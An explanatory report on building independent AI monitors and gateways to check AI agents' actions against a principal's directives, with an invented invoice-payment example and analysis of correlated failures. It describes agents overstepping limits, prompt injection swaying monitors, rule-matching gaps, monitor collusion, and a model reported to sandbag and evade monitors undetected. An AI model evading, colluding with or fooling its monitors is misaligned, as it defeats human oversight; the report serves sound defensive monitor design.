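# Using separate AI monitors, built from different models and run on separate hardware, to check that an AI agent follows its principal's directives

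## What it means to have one AI watch another

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money as well as answer questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its directives are the instructions and limits the principal sets. Agents sometimes break their directives. One remedy is to have a second AI system, called the monitor, judge whether each action of the first, called the main agent, complies. Companies already sell such systems. In February 2026 the analyst firm Gartner published its first market guide to "guardian agents", its name for agents that supervise other agents (The Hacker News, 2026).

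A monitor that only reads logs can report a bad payment but cannot stop it. That requires a gateway, a program that sits between the main agent and its tools and holds each action until the required monitors have approved it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the process. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount. The gateway suspends the call, works out what state it would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the state passes, the gateway lets the call through. Otherwise, it discards the call and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. When there are several monitors, an approval rule determines which of them must agree.

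A person ultimately handles the monitor's alarms, but in current products that person sees few of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor in the company's coding agent. When the monitor refuses an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route on its own, and the system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

The same post lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge how much an action affects. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the agent may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. The cases from the company's incident log are mundane. In one, a user said "cancel my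 job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's.

### Self-review and human review

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI does not rely on its coding agent, Codex, to review its own work, although that would be the cheapest check. Training has optimised the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its developers can test and improve it separately from the main agent.

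Another, simpler reason is that an agent that has misread an invoice still has the misreading in front of it when it checks its work, along with the rest of its messages and tool results. Anthropic's tests hint at how much this matters. The monitor did worse on a small set of overeager actions when it could read the main agent's messages and tool results than when it read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls without the results.

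In these products, a "separate" monitor has a separate role but is not necessarily a very different model. OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent with narrower instructions, and the monitor Anthropic described was Claude Sonnet 4.6, watching other Claude models. The main agent and the monitor may therefore share a lineage, meaning that they descend from the same pretrained model, even if they are sold under different names.

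The older safeguard is a person who approves each action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that someone has to watch the agent while it works, because a reviewer who sees only finished outputs misses errors, and testers cannot anticipate everything a flexible agent might do. But people are slow, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and even more difficult when they interact.

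People also stop reading the prompts they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. In an experiment, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the monitor blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that the monitor let through, so adding human review to the monitor would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

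Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were guarding a test environment that did not belong to them. An engineer with a real database at stake may do much better. Anthropic largely concedes this. Its engineering post calls the monitor "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reads every action, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes. But people stop reading carefully when there are many actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a confined area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer refused 7 of them, and 3 of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

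### An invented example

Consider a company whose agent pays supplier invoices. The company and all the figures about it are invented. The agent works under three directives:

1. Pay only invoices that match an approved order.
2. Never change a supplier's bank details without confirmation by phone.
3. Send anything above $50,000 to a person.

Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a month, such as opening an email, looking up an order, editing a supplier's record or releasing a payment, and 100 of them break a directive. Having people check each action for one minute would take about 1,670 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten people. They would look at 999 harmless actions for every one that breaks a directive.

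If a monitor replaced them and had the error rates that Anthropic measured for its coding agent, it would miss 17% of violations and wrongly flag 0.4% of compliant actions. It would catch 83 of the 100 violations and raise about 400 false alarms. The person reviewing the alarms would get about sixteen a day, of which roughly one in six would be real, and that is manageable. The 17 missed violations are a more serious problem, since one of them could be a changed bank account that receives a supplier's payments for months. These figures give only a sense of scale and don't predict how a monitor would do on invoices, since the 17% is based on 52 recorded actions by a coding agent.

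### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel that studied the problem worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The mechanism must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough that its analysis and tests can be assured to be complete. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this last requirement with being capable of proof.

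A Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory, but when a program needed input or output, it called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged far too many to verify, so it could not serve as the reference monitor either.

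An AI monitor can check every action if the builders put the gateway in the right place. *Kairos* (2026) warns that a monitor attached to the agent's tools sees only the actions that the agent declares, and places its own monitor where data enters and leaves the machine. A gateway on the invoice agent's payment tool does little good if the agent can also log in to the bank's website through a browser. Commercial products deliberately leave some actions unchecked to save time and money. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer in *Auto-review* evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary, and Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without a check. Under Anderson's rule for exemptions, anything that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other requirements itself. Security for the unchecked actions then depends on the sandbox,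 which can be ordinary software.

A monitor can be only partly protected from tampering. Engineers can guard its weights, its instructions and the machine it runs on as they would guard any program. *KNOX* (2026) has the hardware sign a record of which model made the decision, what input it received and what it answered. But the text a language model reads can sway it. Trębacz and colleagues report that deliberate attempts to defeat OpenAI's reviewer led it to wrongly approve some commands. In the invoice example, the monitor needs to read the supplier's email as evidence, but a fraudster can also use that email to address the monitor. If this sways the monitor, whether to call it tampering or bad judgement is partly a matter of definition, because an outsider has steered the monitor without altering it.

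Verification is the requirement that an AI monitor fails outright. A large language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to prove that one will judge every invoice correctly. *KNOX* acknowledges that the signature establishes only that a particular judge gave a particular answer to a particular input, and that whether the answer is correct remains an empirical question. Trębacz and colleagues likewise do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

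Some of the difficulty would remain with any kind of monitor. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) treats a monitor as a computable function μ that takes the sequence of actions so far and returns 1 for "stop" or 0 for "carry on". Here s is a sequence of actions, and sa is s followed by one more action, a. The monitor is sound if μ(sa) = 1 whenever s is permitted and sa is forbidden. It is permissive if μ(s) = 0 whenever s is permitted, and exact if it is both sound and permissive. The paper proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a given sequence is in the set. If no such program exists, every sound monitor blocks infinitely many permitted sequences, and every permissive monitor allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

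A line of code can check the $50,000 limit, so an exact monitor for it is possible, provided the monitor sees every payment and can stop it. The other two directives are harder to check, though for more ordinary reasons than undecidability. A phone call leaves nothing to check unless someone records it, and matching an invoice to an order can depend on what a vague line such as "additional services, June" refers to. *Kairos* points out more generally that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only approve or refuse must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

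Leaving out the language model does not solve this problem. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses no model in its decisions and cites Anderson's criteria, but it acknowledges that its verifiable part is a pattern matcher that an adversary can evade, and that its protection from tampering is partial. The approach in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) looks more workable. It uses a model for questions of meaning, where nothing else scales, and surrounds it with fixed rules, so that the model's approval can never override a rejection by the rules. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), suggests a similar division, with hard blocks for violations that are both certain and severe and probabilistic monitoring for early warning, but it found no study comparing the two approaches on the same tasks. In the invoice example, code would stop any payment over the limit whatever the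 model concluded, and the model would handle the vague invoice lines.

### What a second, different monitor is for

For work that needs judgement, the principal has a monitor whose reliability can be measured but not proven, and such monitors have missed violations in tests so far. The obvious response is to add another monitor. Under proposals for diversity, this monitor would also use a different model and run on a different machine.

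Three worries motivate the use of different models and separate hardware. First, monitors may make the same honest mistake, such as accepting a forged invoice as real. Second, an intruder who controls the machine on which all the monitors run can change all their verdicts at once. Third, a monitor and the main agent, or several monitors, may collude against the principal's interest. Makers of current products don't claim to protect against collusion. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer doesn't protect even against a main agent that schemes alone, because such an agent could submit requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

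Using different models, different hardware and different evidence are separate choices, though it is easy to assume that one brings the others. A different model may catch a forgery that fools the first, and it may be harder to draw into collusion, as the researcher Eric Drexler has argued of diverse AI systems in general. It does not protect against an intruder on a server that both models share. Separate hardware, which aircraft use for their flight computers, limits how far one intruder can reach and can close some of the channels through which monitors might coordinate. But two copies of one model are likely to approve the same forged invoice even if they run on separate machines.

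Different evidence means that each monitor checks the action against its own independent record, such as the order book or the log of phone calls. If two monitors read only the invoice, both may pass a good forgery, even if their models come from rival companies and run on different continents. A monitor that checks the order book will find no matching order. The order book also helps against an intruder who has altered some other file, and against a main agent that misreports what it did, as long as neither can write to the order book.

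## Turning a principal's directives into checks

Before the invoice company adds a second monitor, it has to decide what any monitor should check. "Pay only invoices that match an approved order" is an instruction for the agent, but a monitor needs a yes-or-no question about one pending action.

Some of these questions are factual, such as whether the account number on the payment matches the one in the supplier's record, and a program can answer them. Others require judgement, such as how to treat the vague description "additional services, June", and a language model has to estimate what the principal would want. Most directives raise both kinds of question, so it is better to classify each part of a directive separately.

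| Directive | Factual checks | Judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay only invoices that match an approved order | Is the order in the order book, and approved? Is the supplier the same? Does the total fit within what is still unpaid on the order? | Do the billed lines describe what the company ordered? |
| Never change a supplier's bank details without confirmation by phone | Would money go to an account other than the confirmed one? Does the call log show a call to the supplier's known number since the request arrived? | Does the note of the call show that the supplier confirmed this account? |
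| Send anything above $50,000 to a person | Is the payment above $50,000? Do payments on the same order add up to more than that? | Do several invoices look like one purchase split up? |

The bank-details check is based on where the money would go rather than on whether the agent used the tool for editing suppliers, because an agent could leave the supplier's record alone and type a new account number into a one-off payment. There is a similar gap in Claude Code, where a user can require human approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that the rule does not match if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push", although the command has the same effect.

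The company also has to decide who may waive each check. In Claude Code, fixed patterns block some actions before the monitor sees them, and the monitor then applies rules written in ordinary prose. A "hard" rule blocks an action regardless of what the user says, while a specific request from the user can lift a "soft" one. At the invoice company, the $50,000 limit would be hard, and the check for vague lines would be soft, so the buyer who placed the order could clear a query. One developer's personal exception can override even a soft rule set for the whole organisation.

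Directives also need to be stored permanently outside the conversation. Claude Code's monitor enforces limits that a user states in passing, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript at every check. So a limit can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

### When every monitor misreads the same sentence

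Suppose that by "anything above $50,000" the finance director meant any purchase, and two invoices for $30,000 each arrive for one order. A monitor that takes "anything" to mean any single payment passes both. A monitor built from a different model family and run on separate hardware may well do the same, because it works from the same sentence, as does the main agent. In Claude Code, the agent and the monitor share an instruction file by design, so a clear rule guides both, but bad wording can also mislead them both.

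Anthropic examined cases where its monitor had wrongly allowed a dangerous action, and found that in most of them the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorised it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the monitor accepted this as consent to overwrite the change's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The current documentation requires the user's approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch.

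These cases involve one company's monitor, so they don't show that models of different lineages misread a directive in the same way. If a directive is ambiguous, different models might interpret it differently, and their disagreement would be a useful warning. A directive is more worrying when it has an obvious reading that isn't what the principal meant. Claude Code includes a command that asks a model to flag ambiguous rules, but a model that takes the obvious reading may see nothing to flag.

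An easy remedy is to write down a dozen borderline cases, such as the two half-size invoices or a bill in euros, and have the finance director decide each one before the monitors see them. If the monitors agree with each other but not with the director, the first thing to check is the directive's wording. The directive might then become: "If this payment would bring the total paid on an order above $50,000, hold it until the finance director approves it. If it is unclear which order a payment belongs to, hold it too."

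### Before the action or afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it happens and block it if necessary, or it can review the record later. Claude Code's auto mode, which handles permissions automatically, uses a blocking monitor. If a fixed rule matches an action, that rule decides the outcome. Otherwise, read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without the monitor, and nearly everything else waits for its decision. The monitor now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

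Each such wait adds a round trip to a server. To limit this overhead, Anthropic starts with a quick filter that gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. In its tests, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reviews only the flagged actions, more slowly, reasoning before it answers. This review clears nearly all of the false alarms but also reverses some correct flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full system, the figure used in the invoice example. For large payments, a company might reasonably skip the slower review and send the filter's flags straight to a person.

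*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of the savings from this kind of design. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen a model's output for policy violations, used to add 23% to computing costs. That fell to about 1% after the company began running a light check on all traffic and reserving compute-heavy analysis for what looked risky.

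Anthropic had a model grade sessions of real use from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode were graded as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is also with people approving prompts, so it doesn't show how much a blocking check gains over later review.

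OpenAI has reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. IT Brief Australia reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. The agent never waits for the monitor, and the monitor can judge the session as a whole, but the harm may already be done by then. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. OpenAI sees larger security benefits as the delay shrinks and eventually wants to evaluate actions before they run, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

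Which actions justify the wait? Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report by authors from universities, companies and civil society, names three considerations:

- the stakes of the action
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as keeping a memory or choosing its own tools

The report lists making financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible actions. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

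By these criteria, the invoice agent needs a blocking check when it releases a payment but not when it looks up an order. A change to a supplier's bank details needs a review, but the review can happen after the change is made, because the company can undo the change until the next payment goes out. The review will prevent a loss as long as the gateway holds payments to the new account until the review is complete.

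Some violations don't show in any single action. If an agent splits a purchase to stay under a spending limit, each half looks fine by itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related problem with a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused internal access after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit.

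Any check that spans several actions needs a usable record of them. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership on AI found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. Keeping every record is also expensive, so the invoice company might log every payment and every change to a supplier in full, but log far less about the agent's searches.

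### What the monitor reads

Every monitor needs both the proposed action and the principal's request as input. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so the company added the user's messages back to the input.

Tool results, meaning the files, web pages and query answers that come back to the agent, pose the same problem as the supplier's email. They are evidence, but an outsider may have written them. Claude Code normally withholds them from its monitor, so if an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since partly fixed this by having Claude Code gather some facts itself. For example, before a command that could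 discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the monitor.

The invoice company can likewise take amounts and account numbers from its own records, which are independent of the agent. This doesn't help with the vague line on the invoice, which the monitor still has to read.

A monitor can also miss an unauthorised task if the main agent delegates it to a helper agent. The main agent's instructions take the place of a user's message, so the task would look fully authorised to a monitor watching only the helper. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it is still possible to see that the agent, not the user, came up with it.

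### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The case for giving it to the monitor is that it may be the only place where the purpose of a harmless-looking action appears. If the invoice agent pays $30,000 twice, the payments alone don't show whether it split the bill to avoid the director's review, but its written reasoning might. Anthropic, whose monitor does not read the reasoning, accepts this point and describes the two kinds of check as complementary.

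One objection to showing the monitor the agent's messages is that they may persuade it to approve actions it should block. Anthropic worries about lines such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and its monitor did worse with fuller transcripts, which seems to support the objection. But that test added the agent's messages and tool results together, so their effects can't be separated. Also, an overeager agent is trying to help, so its reasoning contains no plan to deceive that a monitor could find. It would be fairer to test the monitor on an agent that was hiding something.

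The other objection is that the reasoning may leave out what matters. In 2025, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains evidence of the model's misbehaviour.

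OpenAI found Astra less likely to write down such information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

These evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and the company found no sign that the model was encoding hidden reasoning in ordinary text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

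The trend may continue for technical reasons. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without appearing as text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

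OpenAI still reads the reasoning but has called for ways to audit models without relying on it. A builder can do the same by using the reasoning only as evidence against an action. One monitor reads the reasoning and can only raise an alarm, while another judges the action without seeing the reasoning and must still approve it. If the agent's reasoning misleads the first monitor or contains nothing useful, the company still has the protection of the second. The builder also has to retest the monitors whenever the vendor updates the main agent. A company that moved from Sol to Astra could find that every reasoning-based monitor had become weaker, even though the monitors themselves were unchanged.

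### After a flag

The mildest response is to block the action and let the agent find another way, so a false alarm does little harm. Claude Code tells the agent why, usually by naming the rule that triggered the block. But agents can choose bad alternatives. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which the monitor blocked. An agent that keeps trying may also happen on a route that the monitor doesn't recognise, so it makes sense to call in the user after repeated refusals, as Claude Code does.

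Asking a person works well for judgements that the monitor can't settle, as long as the question gives them something specific to judge. Claude Code users turn down 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The gap is consistent with people paying more attention to substantive questions, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because plans also give them more to disagree with. The invoice monitor should tell the clerk that the invoice and the supplier's record give different bank accounts and that the log shows no phone call, rather than just asking "Allow this payment?"

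Suspending the agent makes sense when the flag casts doubt on the whole session. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The invoice company might suspend its agent if the agent was refused a payment to an unconfirmed account and then tried to pay that account another way. The gateway should then hold any payments the agent has already queued, since they may be based on the same mistake.

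A monitor can also fail to return a verdict. It may time out, return something unreadable or run out of room for a long transcript. A vendor's separate safety filter may also block the monitor's request, perhaps because the material under review looks dangerous. Claude Code denies an action that gets no verdict, and can stop the agent's turn if the server fails to return a verdict ten times in a row. Reading and ordinary edits in the project folder continue, because the monitor doesn't check them. If the transcript is too long, Claude Code falls back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*.

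Anthropic is more lenient once a helper agent has finished. If the monitor is unavailable to review the helper's work, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify it. This is defensible because the main agent can check a report before acting on it. A payment needs the stricter rule, so the approval rule should never treat a monitor's failure to respond as approval. Suppliers may then be paid a day late when a monitor is down, so the company should name someone who can approve urgent payments by hand, or staff will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

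A monitor's failure is easier to miss when it reviews actions after they happen, because the agent keeps working without it. A week without alerts could mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor crashed. The monitor should therefore record a verdict for every action it reviews, including harmless ones, and a simple program should alert someone when an action has no verdict.

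## How shared failures reduce the value of a second monitor

Suppose the invoice company's monitor misses 10% of violations, and the company adds a second that also misses 10%. The gateway releases a payment only if both monitors approve it, so a violation gets through only if both miss it. If their misses were independent, that would happen for 10% of 10%, or 1%, of violations. Out of 100 violations a month, one would get through instead of ten.

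That sum holds only if the monitors fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a violation when the first has missed it. Independence is doubtful because some violations are harder to spot than others. A payment to a firm that has never supplied anything is easy to spot, while a forged invoice that copies a real supplier's layout and bills for goods the company did order is hard. A violation that the first monitor has missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the second monitor is likely to miss it too.

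In the 1980s, software engineers worked out how shared failures affect a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The case for the technique depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

### The penalty for hard cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why that assumption is unrealistic. It models programs as picked at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. The same derivation works for monitors.

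Let θ(x) be the chance that a monitor picked at random misses violation x. The average of θ over all violations, written E[θ], is the miss rate of a single monitor. Now pick two monitors separately. On any particular violation x nothing connects them, so both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The joint miss rate, meaning the share of violations that both monitors miss, is the average of that square:

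joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one violation to another. The first term is the naive sum, and the variance is a penalty added to it. A variance is never negative, so on average two monitors picked this way can't do better than the naive sum. They match it only if every violation is equally hard to spot.

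The penalty appears in this derivation even though the monitors don't communicate or copy each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to tossing two similar coins, each with a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the condition is picked at random for both coins together, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

With monitors the gap can be much larger. Suppose 10 of the month's 100 violations are hard, and each monitor misses 82% of those and 2% of the 90 easy ones. The first monitor then misses 8.2 hard violations and 1.8 easy ones, the same 10% as before. The second misses 82% of those 8.2 and 2% of those 1.8, so 6.76 violations get past both. The formula gives the same result, since 0.01 from the naive calculation plus a variance of 0.0576 is 0.0676.

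A third monitor of the same kind lowers the figure only to 5.5%, and getting below the 1% that the naive calculation gave for two monitors would take twelve. The first two monitors catch nearly all of the easy violations, so mostly hard ones remain, and each further monitor catches few of those.

These percentages are invented, and the split between hard and easy is sharp, but Eckhardt and Lee found a large effect in a much milder example. Nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it takes seventeen programs to reach that level.

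### Monitors with different weak points

The formula assumes that both monitors come from the same population, so what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the versions come from different development methods. For monitors, this means giving monitor A its own difficulty function, θA, and monitor B another, θB. The joint miss rate becomes:

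E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance replaces the variance here. It is positive if violations that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B, and zero if a violation's difficulty for A is no guide to its difficulty for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when violations that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two monitors then catch more violations together than independent ones would.

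In the worked example, suppose each monitor still has ten hard violations in every hundred, but not necessarily the same ten. The joint miss rate then depends on how many they share:

| Share of A's hard violations that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.76% |
| 50% | 3.56% |
| 10% | 1.00% |
| 0% | 0.36% |

The naive figure is right in the 10% row, because 10% of all violations are hard for B and it does no worse on the ones that are hard for A. In the last row, the monitors have no hard cases in common, and the joint miss rate is about a third of the naive figure. Each monitor on its own misses 10% in every row. So a company that knows only its monitors' individual scores can't tell whether a second monitor would catch a third of the violations the first one misses or nearly all of them.

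Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) concede in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that negative covariance, the bottom row of the table, may be unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They think it is more plausible for methods of finding faults, such as testing a program or inspecting its code, because different methods can target different faults. Combining such methods is closer to monitoring than N-version programming is. In their model, each method has some chance of overlooking each fault, and replacing "fault" with "violation" gives the formulas above.

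In the model, a company that spends its budget on repeating the same method faces the variance penalty and diminishing returns, since the faults that survive the first round are mostly those the method is bad at finding. If the company switches to another method, the covariance replaces the variance, and it may be smaller or even negative. Running one language model twice over the same payment is close to the first case. Pairing it with a monitor that works differently is an attempt at the second, though the company would have to measure whether another vendor's model is different enough.

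Littlewood and colleagues add that finding many faults may not make a program much more reliable, because some faults cause far more failures than others. Violations also differ in cost, and a forger will probably put more work into a large invoice than a small one. If each hard violation in the example costs ten times as much as an easy one, the 6.76% of violations that the two identical monitors miss account for 35% of the total cost.

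### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The mathematics does not establish how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen geometric conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each was given a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all the programs.

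The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of such shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

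About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Similar backgrounds don't seem to explain the shared faults, because those that the researchers had analysed all occurred at both universities. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had been hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

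The specification could also have caused the shared faults, since all the programmers worked from it. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from unclear wording. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the common specification for shared mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests the idea.

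The result annoyed some advocates of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. The original paper covered only one small program, and it concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that they don't work.

### The same experiment with coding agents

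Forty years later, AI has made it easy to write the same program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening and advanced to testing on a million random inputs.

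Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Comparing this ratio of 3.7 with Knight and Leveson's ratio of about ten is misleading, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and so raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. The Pascal programs alone had 419 shared failures, against 2.7 expected.

Programs written by different coding agents can still fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues examined 158 pairs of programs from different agents, where each program had failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

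The paper attributes many of the shared failures to places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous". Its analysis of the causes suggests that these places were mostly hard rather than ambiguous. The most common mistake concerned two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often, but not always, the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 units apart and the third lies 1 unit to the side of the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program that computed the larger circle would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 5.

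Two other conditions were truly ambiguous, because the specification didn't say which of two angles to compare, and the choice mattered in borderline cases. But they account for fewer of the faulty programs. So rewording the invoice company's directive until nobody can misread it is worthwhile, but it won't make the monitors' failures independent. A monitor could understand "pay only invoices that match an approved order" and still take a matching order number as proof that the invoice is real. Like the circle shortcut, this check works most of the time, and several models may adopt it.

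Ron and colleagues also tested voting by forming all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and letting the majority decide each output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they take as strong evidence that the technique is useful.

Most of that drop came from outvoting the one very poor program, which slightly longer testing would probably have removed. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The share with no failures is less sensitive to outliers, and it rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups, a real but modest gain. The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening never failed, so a company that chose Codex would not have needed voting on this task.

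### How much of the possible gain remains

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. To measure shared failures, the researchers compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. If each program fails 6 of 30 tests, the expected overlap is 6 × 6 / 30, or 1.2 tests.

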